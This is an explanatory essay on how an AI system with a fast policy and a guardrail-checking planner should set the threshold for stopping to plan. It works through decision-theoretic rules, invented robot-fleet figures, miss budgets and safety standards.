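# When should an AI system stop to plan? Setting the threshold when catastrophes are rare and planning is expensive

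## Fast policies, slow planning and the trigger between them

An AI system that acts in the world, such as a robot or a self-driving car, can choose its actions with a fast policy, a planner, or both. A *fast policy* is a neural network trained to map sensor readings to an action in a single run. A *planner* is a slower method that predicts the result of each candidate action and compares the predictions to choose one. In systems with both, the fast policy handles most decisions, and the planner runs only when a *trigger score*, usually a measure of uncertainty, rises above the *deliberation threshold*.

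The threshold limits how much computing time goes to planning. If the system's safety checks run only inside the planner, the threshold also determines which actions go unchecked, because every action the fast policy takes on its own skips those checks. If only a handful of decisions in many millions would end in catastrophe, the trigger has to detect very rare events, and its designers may never have seen one.

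### LeCun's two modes

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, proposes but does not implement an AI agent that plans with a learned model of the world. A perception module turns sensor readings x into a compact description of the present state, s[0] = Enc(x). A world model predicts the state that would follow from an action. A cost module gives each state a single number, called its energy, and the agent tries to stay in low-energy states. An actor module produces the actions.

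The planner in this scheme is "Mode-2". The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T]. The world model predicts the states that would follow, s[1] to s[T], and the cost module adds up their energies to get F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]). The actor then changes the sequence to lower F, and the loop repeats until it settles on a low-energy sequence. The agent carries out the first action or first few, observes the world again, and starts over. Control engineers have long called this procedure model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs in that the agent learns its world model and much of its cost function. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still uses "Mode-2" for systems that evaluate predicted futures before they act.

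"Mode-1" is the fast policy. A policy module A maps the state straight to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]), in one pass.

The cost module handles safety. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may change it, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. The intrinsic cost includes the terms that implement "safety guardrails". A *guardrail* is a safety constraint or penalty that the planner applies to predicted outcomes. In a robot that carries pans around a kitchen, one guardrail might add a very large cost to any predicted state with boiling water near a person. LeCun (2024) made guardrails more central in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides. There, guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted trajectory, not only its end, and the resulting systems should be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The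 abstract for another of his talks, NYU Abu Dhabi's *Objective-Driven AI*, makes the stronger claim that guardrails "guarantee the system's controllability and safety".

### How an action gets past the guardrail

A guardrail of this kind needs a predicted outcome to evaluate, but in Mode-1 the agent chooses its action without making a prediction. LeCun states explicitly that the reactive process uses neither the world model nor the cost. The cost module still runs in the background, computing the energy of the present state and storing it in memory for later training. The agent may also predict the next state so that it can correct the world model once the real next state arrives. Neither the energy nor the prediction influences the action. If the kitchen robot spills the pan in Mode-1, the spill's high energy is recorded only afterward.

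So even with a perfect world model and perfectly written guardrails, safety by design covers only the planned actions. It extends to the whole agent if a mechanism reliably sends dangerous decisions to Mode-2, or if the fast policy is safe on its own.

LeCun's design offers some hope of the latter, because the agent can train its fast policy on its own plans. It first runs Mode-2 to obtain an optimal action ǎ[t] for each state s[t]. It then adjusts the policy module to reduce a divergence D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])), which measures how far the policy's action is from the planned one. LeCun says the agent has "compiled" a planned skill into a reactive one, much as a learner driver stops having to think about the clutch. Since the planned actions all passed the guardrail, a policy that copies them well should also behave acceptably, with far less computation. This is a fair argument for familiar situations,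 which make up most of what the agent encounters.

A fast policy trained to imitate a planner is a weaker substitute for it where catastrophes are likely. Training reduces the difference between the policy's action and the planner's, but a small difference in action can make a large difference in outcome. A grip slightly looser than the planned one may drop the pan. In a situation unlike any in training, the policy still produces an action, with no guarantee that the planner would have accepted it. The policy also learns the planner's habits, including its mistakes, but doesn't keep the planner's check on actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly observes that policies trained on a model's imagined trajectories can retain the model's biases, even though they may no longer query the model once in use.

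LeCun gives no rule for choosing between the modes, so a builder of such an agent would have to supply the trigger. The natural place for it is the configurator, the module he puts in charge of executive control and calls the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

### The price of a planning call

LeCun rejects planning every time because Mode-2, his agent's planning mode, is "onerous". The agent has a single world-model engine, which can serve only one task at a time, while many policy modules can run side by side. A planning call therefore takes time and also prevents the agent from planning for its other tasks until the call ends.

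*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports a measured planning time of 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model from Meta that controls a robot arm, on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. To choose an action, the system draws 800 random candidates, predicts where each would leave the arm, keeps the best, and draws the next 800 from around those. It does this ten times. The same paper tested planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, which took 4 minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere took 18 actions in these experiments, so planning took just under five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and about 72 minutes with Cosmos. The training videos ran at four frames a second with one action between each frame and the next, so a human operator was in effect choosing a movement every quarter of a second, 64 times as fast as V-JEPA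 2-AC.

In those 16 seconds, the search looked only one action ahead. Looking further is harder because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length and prediction errors accumulate. The planner also had no guardrails in LeCun's sense. It minimised the distance between the predicted state and an image of the goal, with a cap on how far the arm could move in one step. A planner that had to predict an accident several steps away, and check for it, would have more to compute.

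*From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 survey, still quotes the 16-second figure, but other recent work has reduced the search itself. LeWM, a recent world model, plans the standard way, evaluating 300 candidates in each of up to 30 rounds, or up to 9,000 for one plan. *LeWAM* (2026) replaces this search with five steps of gradient descent, which improve a plan by following the slope of the function that scores it. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into position, it reached goals 25 steps away in 94.7% of trials, compared with 68.7% for LeWM's search. *WA-JEPA* (2026) refines a single proposed action sequence instead of evaluating a whole population of them.

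The 16-second figure comes from one system on one graphics card, and the system's designers list ways to shorten it. If planning ever becomes fast enough to run at every decision, the threshold can be set to its minimum, and most of the difficulty will disappear, leaving only the planner's own errors. Until then, an AI system has to limit how often it calls the planner.

### Where the idea of a trigger comes from

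The rationing problem predates these systems. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it a general form in their work on metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice of action, minus the loss from the time spent. Further thought is worthwhile only while that value is positive. But calculating the value exactly can take more computation than the planning it was meant to save. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) note in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* that no generally applicable exact method exists, and that in practice designers usually fix the amount of planning in advance. They instead train a controller to decide when to plan. Pausing to plan can itself be dangerous, so a single penalty for every planning call is a simplification.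 In one of their examples, a robot crossing a radioactive site does best to stop and plan where the radiation is low.

Neuroscientists studying habit arrived at a similar question. Rats that have learned to work for a food can later be taught to dislike it, for instance by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained rats then work less for the food, but rats with long training carry on as before, even though they would now rather avoid it. Their habit no longer depends on its consequences, much like an action in Mode-1.

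Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that two systems in the brain compete for control of behaviour. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes them as a "tree", which builds a model of the task and searches it, and a "cache", which stores only how much reward each action tends to bring. The system with less uncertain estimates of the actions' values gets control. Later experiments gave the division some support. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found that volunteers' choices shifted towards the cached kind when part of the right prefrontal cortex was disrupted. However, *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* points to models that challenge the split into two systems. The dispute matters less for an engineer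 who builds the two parts separately.

Daw's rule compares uncertainties and leaves out time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, put time in. In their model the habit system keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action, where a simpler model would keep one number. From these distributions it computes the "value of perfect information", VPI: how much the animal could expect to gain from knowing an action's true value. Such knowledge pays only if it would change the choice, either because the favourite turns out worse than the runner-up or because some other action turns out better than the favourite. Against this stands the cost of deliberation, R̄τ, where τ is the time it takes and R̄ is the average reward the animal earns per unit of time. The animal deliberates about an action only when

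VPI > R̄τ.

In the terms used above, VPI is a trigger score and R̄τ is a deliberation threshold. The threshold rises with the average reward rate, R̄, because the agent forgoes more reward for each second it deliberates.

Two of the model's assumptions cause problems when it is applied to safety. It assumes that the planning system has perfect information, which no learned world model has. It also computes VPI entirely from the habit system's own estimates. Keramati and colleagues give a case where this goes wrong. If someone tells a person that the situation has changed, the news reaches the planning system but leaves the cached values, and therefore VPI, unchanged. Similarly, a fast policy that is confidently wrong gives a low trigger score to the decisions that need a high one, and its estimates don't reflect a catastrophe that has never happened.

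### The terms, with a car in a driveway

A driver backs out of the same driveway every morning. A glance in the mirror (the fast policy) is normally enough, but sometimes the driver feels uneasy, gets out and walks round the car (the planner). The driver has a firm rule never to reverse towards a person, but this guardrail can prevent an accident only on mornings when the driver looks properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child is behind the car on four of 1,000 mornings, and that the driver gets out on 50 mornings, including three of those four.

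| Term | Meaning | In the driveway |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger score | The number the system computes at each decision to judge whether it can trust the fast policy; a higher score means less trust | The driver's unease |
| Deliberation threshold | The trigger score above which the system calls the planner | How uneasy the driver must feel before getting out |
| Dangerous decision | A decision at which the fast policy's action would cause a catastrophe | A morning with a child behind the car |
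| Base rate, π | The share of all decisions that are dangerous | 4 in 1,000 |
| Call rate | The share of all decisions at which the system calls the planner | 50 in 1,000 |
| Miss rate, μ | The share of dangerous decisions at which the trigger fails to call the planner | 1 in 4 |
| False alarm | A planning call at a decision that was not dangerous | Each of the 47 walks round a clear driveway |
| Planner failure rate, q | Among dangerous decisions at which the system calls the planner, the share that still end in catastrophe | How often the driver walks round, overlooks the child and reverses |
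| Miss budget | The number of catastrophes that the people responsible will tolerate over a stated period, converted into a highest allowed miss rate | For most families, none in a lifetime of mornings |

The miss rate is measured over the mornings that needed planning, and the call rate over all mornings. If four mornings in 1,000 need planning and the driver misses one, the miss rate is one in four, which sounds alarming even though the driver missed only once in 1,000 mornings.

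Here a higher trigger score means less trust, so raising the threshold means less planning. The driver needs a stronger feeling of unease before getting out, which leads to fewer false alarms and usually more misses. (In systems that score confidence instead of doubt, raising the threshold means more planning.) The right balance depends on how bad each kind of error is. Overall accuracy doesn't help find that balance, because a driver who never gets out of the car makes the right choice on 996 mornings out of 1,000.

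## What the best threshold would be if the risks were known

To decide how much unease should make them get out of the car, the driver in the driveway needs to know how likely a child is to be behind it, how bad an accident would be, and how long it would take to walk round and check. If we had the same information about an AI system, we could work out the best deliberation threshold with a few lines of algebra. Nobody knows the likelihood or the loss precisely for a catastrophe that has never happened, but we can still use the algebra to work out how much harm a bad guess does.

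### Comparing two expected losses

For a single decision, let p be the probability, given the trigger's score, that the fast policy's action would cause a catastrophe with a loss of L. If the system takes the action without stopping to plan, its expected loss is pL.

If the system calls the planner instead, it pays c for the computation and h for any harm the delay does. The planner fails in a share q of dangerous decisions, so an expected loss of pqL remains. The total is c + h + pqL, which is less than pL when

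p(1 − q)L > c + h.

The left side is the expected loss that the planner prevents, and the right side is the loss from calling it. The system should therefore plan whenever p exceeds (c + h)/((1 − q)L).

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) let the machine reject a character it could not read reliably, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, summarised his result as a rule to reject when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on the relative weights of error and rejection. Engineers now call this Chow's rule, and they call the choice to abstain the reject option.

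Rejecting a character carried a fixed penalty, whatever happened to it next, whereas the inequality above also allows for a planner that makes mistakes. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states this version for a model that can pass hard cases to a fallible expert. The model should defer when the expert's expected loss is lower than its own by at least the penalty for deferring.

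The decision therefore depends on the difference between the two systems, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) also finds for pairs of classifiers. If the planner would cause the same accident as the fast policy, calling it is a waste, however high the trigger score. Strictly, q should be the planner's failure rate at that particular score. Ordinary differences in planner quality have little effect on the rule. Raising q from 1% to 50% only about doubles the probability at which planning becomes worthwhile, while raising it from 1% to 99% multiplies that probability by 99.

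### From a probability to a score

A trigger usually produces a score with no direct meaning as a probability. Bayes' rule supplies the link. Let f₁(s) be the relative frequency of score s among dangerous decisions, and f₀(s) its relative frequency among safe ones. Their ratio is the *likelihood ratio*, and

p/(1 − p) = [π/(1 − π)] × [f₁(s)/f₀(s)].

In the invented driveway example, the driver felt uneasy enough to get out on three in four dangerous mornings and on 47 of 996 safe ones, so unease that strong was about 16 times as common on dangerous mornings. When the driver felt it, the probability that a child was behind the car rose from 0.4% to 6%.

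When p and π are both tiny, the formula reduces to p ≈ π × f₁(s)/f₀(s). Putting this into the earlier inequality gives the rule for the score. The system should call the planner when

f₁(s)/f₀(s) > (c + h)/((1 − q)Lπ), approximately.

The right side can be called the ratio threshold. If the likelihood ratio always rises with the score, each ratio threshold corresponds to one deliberation threshold. A likelihood-ratio test also misses no more dangers than any other rule that uses the same score and has the same rate of false alarms. This makes it optimal in the sense of the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, to whom Soen and colleagues trace their deferral rule.

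The product πL is the expected loss from an average unplanned decision. If the planner can prevent more of that loss than a call costs, the ratio threshold is below 1. The system then plans by default and uses the score to find decisions safe enough to leave unplanned. Otherwise, the fast policy is the default, and the system uses the score to find decisions dangerous enough to stop for. Weather forecasters use the same division. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) consider someone who knows only how often bad weather occurs. That person should always take precautions if the cost of the precautions divided by the possible loss is below that frequency, and should never take them otherwise.

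### Ten dangers in ten billion decisions

All the figures in this example are invented. A fleet of robots makes 10 billion decisions a year. One in a billion is dangerous (π = 10⁻⁹), or ten a year. The planner fails in 1% of the dangerous decisions that reach it, each call to it costs one cent, and delay does no harm.

Suppose a catastrophe costs $1 billion. The average unplanned decision then has an expected loss of $1, a hundred times the price of a planning call. The ratio threshold is about 0.01, so the fleet should skip planning only when the score indicates that danger is less than about a hundredth as likely as average. If a catastrophe costs $1 million, the average expected loss is a tenth of a cent and the ratio threshold is about 10, so the fleet should plan only when danger is at least about ten times as likely as average.

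Call rates and miss rates also depend on how the scores are distributed. In the simplest useful model, scores for safe decisions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for dangerous decisions have the same distribution shifted up to a mean of 3. The likelihood ratio at score s is then e^(3s − 4.5), which equals 1 at the midpoint, 1.5, and grows about twentyfold with each standard deviation. The best deliberation threshold is the score at which the likelihood ratio equals the ratio threshold, or 1.5 + ln(ratio threshold)/3.

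| | Catastrophe costs $1 billion | Catastrophe costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio threshold | 0.0101 | 10.1 |
| Deliberation threshold | −0.03 | 2.27 |
| Call rate | 51% | 1.2% |
| Miss rate | 0.12% | 23% |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.11 | 2.4 |
| Yearly cost of planning | $51 million | $1.2 million |
| Yearly cost of planning and catastrophes together | $163 million | $3.6 million |
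| The same, if the fleet always plans | $200 million | $100 million |
| The same, if the fleet never plans | $10 billion | $10 million |

With $1 billion at stake, the deliberation threshold is almost exactly the average score of a safe decision. The fleet can skip the planner on nearly half its decisions because dangerous decisions very rarely score that low. Compared with planning every time, this saves $49 million a year in computation and adds one catastrophe about every 83 years.

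When a catastrophe costs $1 million, the cheapest policy misses almost a quarter of the dangers. Planning every time would prevent 2.3 more catastrophes a year, worth $2.3 million, but would cost an extra $99 million. A regulator might still find 2.4 catastrophes a year unacceptable, whatever it costs to prevent them, and would then need a miss budget instead of this rule.

With a weaker score, the fleet should stay closer to its default. If the two distributions were only one standard deviation apart, the fleet with $1 billion at stake should plan on practically every decision. With $1 million at stake, it should plan on about one decision in 400 and would miss 97% of the dangers. A better score reduces both kinds of error. At five standard deviations, the $1 billion fleet should plan on only 6% of decisions and would miss 0.03% of the dangers.

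### Why almost every planning call is a false alarm

With $1 billion at stake, the fleet calls the planner 5.1 billion times a year, and about ten of those calls are for dangerous decisions. The calls are worth the cost, because they come to about $5 million per dangerous decision and give the planner a 99% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss each time. An engineer reading the logs would find more than 500 million false alarms for each danger and might wrongly conclude that the threshold was far too low.

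In evolutionary medicine, this pattern is called the smoke detector principle. Nesse (2018), in a paper of that name, uses it to explain why the body's defences, such as panic and vomiting, so often respond when there is no threat. In his example, an animal uses 100 calories fleeing from a noise and loses 10,000 in a lion attack. It does best to flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%, and Nesse concludes that 99% of its flights will be normal false alarms. Strictly, the 99% applies only to noises at the cutoff, since louder noises are more likely to come from a lion.

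The calls at the cutoff are also the ones to examine when judging a threshold. In the $1 billion version of the fleet, only one call in 99 billion at the cutoff would meet a danger, which is just enough to justify spending a cent on planning for each call. Moving the threshold either way would lose money. A high share of false alarms can still be a sign of waste, for instance if somebody has exaggerated L, but the share alone isn't enough to tell whether the planning is wasteful.

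*Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks by simulating a controller that plans ahead and disconnects any sensor flagged as tampered with. Lowering the detector's threshold from 8.5 to 7 raised false alarms from about 1.5% to 5% of runs, and detection of one type of attack from 29% to 53%. Disconnecting a healthy sensor added 1 to 4% to running costs in that experiment, while an undetected attack on the energy sensor added 62 to 75%. Some other undetected attacks had little effect. A single figure for L doesn't capture this variation. If the kitchen robot's score reflects only the probability of an accident, the same threshold applies to dropping a spoon and to spilling boiling water near a person.

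### When π and L are guesses

The base rate and the loss enter the rule only through their product. If a designer underestimates either one tenfold, the ratio threshold comes out ten times too high. The deliberation threshold moves less, by 0.77 standard deviations in the normal model, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Even so, if a catastrophe costs $1 billion and the designer assumes $100 million, the call rate falls from 51% to 23%, the miss rate rises about tenfold to 1.2%, and the total yearly cost rises by $76 million. Assuming $10 billion instead would raise it by only $16 million.

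Overestimating the cost of a catastrophe is sometimes more expensive than underestimating it. If a catastrophe actually costs $1 million, a tenfold overestimate adds $3.8 million a year, while a tenfold underestimate adds $1.8 million. When the error is very large, underestimating is far more expensive. A designer who sets the threshold for $1 million when a catastrophe actually costs $1 billion should expect 2.4 catastrophes a year and about $2.4 billion in annual costs. Setting it for $1 billion when the actual cost is $1 million adds $48 million a year, nearly all of it for planning.

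A designer who is unsure of πL and wants to minimise expected cost should use the average of πL over all the plausible values, because expected cost rises linearly with πL. The largest values will usually dominate that average. Someone who thinks losses of $1 million and $1 billion are equally likely should set the threshold as if the loss were about $500 million.

A dispute over criminal justice shows that a forecasting model's usefulness can depend on the assumed loss from a missed case. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department chose to treat a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and Berk and colleagues built a model on that ratio. *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009) points out that at 10:1, ignoring the model and treating everyone as low risk would have produced a smaller total loss. The two policies would have produced equal losses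 at 15:1, and at 100:1 the model would have reduced the loss by 38%.

Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, draws two lessons from the same rule. The first is that the threshold is an economic quantity, so a system needs a way to reset it when the stakes change. The second is that designers should rely as little as possible on π, because "tail frequencies are exactly what history gets wrong". He would rather reduce the miss rate and limit how much damage any one action can do. This advice is sensible, but a designer who follows it still has to decide how much the system should plan, and that decision implies some guess about π.

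The estimate of p can also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The fleet's rule requires distinguishing a one-in-a-billion danger from a one-in-100-billion danger, and no ordinary test set is large enough to check that distinction.

A small error in the score model can greatly change the best call rate. Suppose 1% of dangers have the same pattern of trigger scores as safe decisions. Even a very low score then makes danger at most 100 times less likely than average. With $1 billion at stake, the best call rate rises from 51% to 94%. If slightly more than 1% of dangers have this pattern, the fleet should plan every time.

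Since the right threshold is so uncertain, it makes sense to compare triggers over a range of thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues argue for this approach in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). They find that papers at three machine-learning conferences mostly use a fixed threshold or count only the top-ranked cases, and they recommend scores such as the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability forecast. Palmer and Richardson explain that a standard skill score based on the Brier score equals a forecast's average economic value over all ratios of cost to loss between 0 and 1. But the relevant ratios for the fleet lie between about one in 100 billion and one in 100 million, and an even average over the whole range would give them almost no weight. Flores and colleagues' "clipped" Brier score suits this problem better because it covers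 only a chosen range of thresholds.

### Do rarer catastrophes cost more?

If every cost stays fixed, the ratio threshold rises without limit as the base rate π falls. Suppose a catastrophe costs the fleet $1 billion but the base rate is one in 10¹⁵, or one dangerous decision every 100,000 years. At the best threshold, the fleet then calls the planner on about two decisions in a million and misses 94% of dangers.

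A detector of limited power should stop firing once the event it detects is rare enough. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) analyses a weather warning whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 10, for a user whose precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss. By his formula, no warning is worth acting on if the event's probability is below about 1 in 91.

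Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, objects to this conclusion. He accepts that a detector should stop raising alarms if losses are fixed, but argues that in many high-stakes fields they aren't. Missing one event in financial monitoring can do far more damage than a fixed loss implies, and rare engineering failures often bring disproportionate losses. He therefore makes the loss from a miss grow roughly as 1/π. This keeps πL constant, so the ratio threshold no longer depends on how rare the event is.

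His simulations compare ways of choosing an alarm threshold as events become rarer, from one in 100 to one in a million. In his moderate-accuracy setting, the threshold that maximises the F1 score, a common measure of detection, rose from about 0.55 to 0.99, where the system raises almost no alarms. His own measure divides the detection rate by a weighted sum of the false-alarm rate and a constant, and its best threshold barely moved. But that formula doesn't include π, so the stable threshold follows from the definition and is not evidence that real losses grow as 1/π. He supports that claim with examples but no measurements.

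Taken literally, the claim fails for sufficiently rare catastrophes. To keep πL at $1 while the base rate falls to one in 10¹⁵, a catastrophe would have to cost $1 quadrillion, several times the world's yearly economic output. Stephenson notes that losses have a finite upper bound. He adds that a more extreme event can cause a larger or smaller loss, because people are more vulnerable to it but it usually affects a smaller area. Another weather paper, *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023), studies a type of forecast designed for users whose ratio of cost to loss shrinks in step with the base rate. The forecast's design assumes that link, and the paper presents the idea behind it as a hypothesis.

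Stephenson offers a sounder reason for caution. The rule minimises average loss, but an operator may care more about avoiding one ruinous year. In his example, a hazard occurs on one day in 30 and precautions again cost a tenth of the loss. The average monthly loss is lowest when warnings go out on 8% of hazard-free days, but the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest when they go out on 23%. If a single catastrophe would bankrupt an operator, the operator can account for this by setting L above the direct damage. This lowers the threshold, although it will still rise as π shrinks.

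### When stopping to plan does harm

The fleet's delays have so far been harmless, but a car travelling at 30 metres a second may not have time to plan. If an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead and the planner needs two seconds, the plan arrives at the moment of impact. In such emergencies, q in the rule is close to 1, so calling the planner gains almost nothing.

A pause can also cause an accident where the fast policy would have been safe, as when a car hesitates while joining a motorway and another hits it from behind. This harm belongs in h, and even a very small risk of it can change the best threshold. Suppose the delay from one planning call in a billion causes a $1 billion accident. Then h is $1 per call, a hundred times the cost of the computation. The ratio threshold rises from 0.01 to about 1, the best call rate falls from 51% to 7%, and the miss rate rises from 0.12% to 7%.

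The higher threshold is also safer. The fleet would suffer about 5.2 catastrophes a year at the old threshold, nearly all from delay, and 1.4 at the new one. Delay is therefore the strongest argument for a high threshold, because the higher threshold benefits the people at risk as well as whoever pays for the computing.

The argument's scope depends on what the system does while it plans. A robot arm over a table can usually hold still, and a car may have room to slow down. The cost of a call therefore varies from moment to moment. Chow's rule can allow for this. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of abstaining as c(x), a function of the situation x. The threshold would then be high in fast traffic and low at a standstill. For the same reason, Budd's robot does best to plan where the radiation is low. But the system needs an estimate of h before it plans, so the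 estimate has to come from something as quick as the fast policy, and it may be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations as that policy.

*The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells an example from Nesse's work on panic, in which an impala hears a noise behind a bush. Investigating before reacting would take time, and that delay would itself be dangerous. The impala can safely skip the investigation because its quick response, running away, is also the cautious one. A car's fast policy offers the same protection only if it brakes reliably in an emergency. If the policy was trained only on smooth driving, a high threshold for planning would avoid the delay but leave the car relying on an untested emergency response.

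## From a tolerated number of catastrophes to a required detection rate

A regulator who won't accept 2.4 catastrophes a year from the hypothetical robot fleet can decide how many a year are tolerable. The designers then calculate what share of dangers the trigger must catch to keep the fleet within that limit. This calculation doesn't require a price for a catastrophe.

### The miss budget

Let N be the number of decisions in a year and B the number of catastrophes that the regulator will tolerate in that year. The fleet meets the budget when

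Nπ[μ + (1 − μ)q] ≤ B.

Nπ is the number of dangerous decisions, which is ten a year for the fleet. The bracket is the share of them that end in catastrophe. A share μ never reaches the planner, so the fast policy causes the accident. The remaining 1 − μ reach the planner, which fails in a share q of them. Solving for the miss rate gives

μ ≤ (B/(Nπ) − q)/(1 − q).

Suppose the regulator tolerates 0.2 catastrophes a year, or one every five years on average. At most 2% of the year's ten dangers can then end in catastrophe. The planner fails in 1% of the dangers that reach it, so the trigger can miss only about 1% of dangers and has to catch about 99%. This budget is an average, so a fleet that exactly met it would still have at least one catastrophe in about 18% of years, if catastrophes were independent.

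Safety engineers use nearly the same formula for chemical plants. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) explains the version in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The engineer estimates how often an accident would happen without protection, then divides the tolerable frequency by that estimate to get the highest allowed probability that the protection fails when needed. For the fleet, this limit is 0.2/10, or 2%, for the trigger and planner together. The standard groups these limits into four levels. The least strict runs from 1% to 10% and includes the fleet's 2%, while the strictest allows at most one failure in 10,000.

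The standard doesn't set a tolerable level of risk. Brown lists what usually goes into that decision, including the law, guidance from regulators, industry standards, expert advice and the concerns of the people exposed. Someone still has to choose B, as they did with how large a loss to assign to a catastrophe.

With a budget for catastrophes, designers don't have to put a number on how bad a catastrophe is, but they still have to estimate how common dangers are. If dangers are ten times as common as they assumed, the same threshold leads to ten times as many catastrophes. IEC 61508 limits one kind of underestimate. An engineer can't claim that a plant's ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours unless that system itself meets the standard. Without this limit, an optimistic claim about the control system would weaken the requirement on the system that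 protects against its failures. A similar rule for AI systems could limit how safe designers may assume a fast policy to be.

### When the planner's own failures exceed the budget

If the regulator lowers the budget to 0.05 catastrophes a year, the formula gives a negative miss rate, which means no threshold can meet the budget. Even if the fleet planned at every decision, the planner would fail in 1% of the year's ten dangers, causing 0.1 catastrophes a year. This floor, Nπq, falls only if the planner improves, the fast policy becomes safer or the fleet makes fewer decisions. With a planner failure rate of 0.1%, for example, a miss rate of 0.4% would meet the budget.

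The share of decisions that need planning rises quickly as the budget approaches the floor. If the trigger scores of safe and dangerous decisions are three standard deviations apart, as in the earlier model, the system must plan on 25% of decisions to meet a budget of 0.2, 54% to meet a budget of 0.11, and all of them to meet a budget of 0.1.

The floor may also be higher than it looks, because the planner failure rate q may rise as the miss rate falls. Lowering the threshold sends the planner extra dangers, which had low trigger scores because they resembled ordinary situations. If the planner uses the same sensors and the same learned description of the scene as the trigger, it may fail on these dangers too. An engineer who measured q only on dangers with high scores would then underestimate it.

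### What a 1% miss rate costs

The number of planning calls needed for a 1% miss rate depends on how well the trigger score separates dangerous decisions from safe ones. In the normal model, the deliberation threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations below the average score of a dangerous decision.

| Standard deviations between the two score distributions | Deliberation threshold | Call rate | Yearly cost of planning |
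|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.33 | 63% | $63 million |
| 3 | 0.67 | 25% | $25 million |
| 4 | 1.67 | 5% | $5 million |

A designer who fixes the miss rate and then looks for the lowest call rate is following Neyman and Pearson, who proposed in 1933 to fix the rate of one kind of error and make the other as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) applies this idea to machine-learning classifiers. The paper distinguishes this approach from methods that weight each kind of error, which don't guarantee a limit on either error rate.

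The two approaches are more closely related than this suggests, because every budget implies a cost per catastrophe. At three standard deviations, the threshold for a 1% miss rate is the one Chow's rule would choose if a catastrophe cost about $120 million. At four, the implied cost is about $37 million. A fixed budget therefore requires the operator to spend more per catastrophe prevented when the trigger is poor. This is a weakness of budgets, because an operator with a better trigger can stop sooner even though further prevention is cheaper. British safety regulators partly correct for this by asking operators to keep risks "as low as is reasonably practicable", which can require going beyond the minimum.

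### Dividing the budget among kinds of danger

A fleet's designers may want a separate limit for each kind of danger it faces. There is a precedent in aviation, where the International Federation of Airworthiness describes a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems. If we assume that 100 different failure conditions could cause a fatal accident and divide the target equally among them, each can occur at most once per billion hours. The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples* similarly divides a tolerable death rate equally among ten sources of risk at one site.

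Equal shares are easy to administer but can waste planning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robots make nine billion decisions a year in quiet warehouses and one billion in busy streets, with five dangers in each. If the scores are three standard deviations apart, a 1% miss rate in both places requires 2.5 billion planning calls. Allowing 1.8% in the warehouses and 0.2% in the streets produces the same number of misses with 2.1 billion calls, because street calls are nine times as likely to involve a danger. This saves $4 million a year, but warehouse workers might reasonably object to bearing almost all the remaining risk from misses.

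With only an overall limit, the fleet could miss every danger of one kind. If 1% of dangers involve glass doors, a fleet that misses all of those and nothing else has an overall miss rate of 1%. Similarly, *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) notes that a driver warning system that catches 95% of dangers overall may do worse in the rain, and it lists guarantees for specific conditions as future work.

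### Dividing the budget among steps

When a task has several dangerous steps, designers can divide the acceptable chance of a miss over the whole task by the number of steps. If a delivery has ten dangerous steps and the chance of any miss should be at most 1%, a miss rate of 0.1% at each step is enough. This works even if the misses are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

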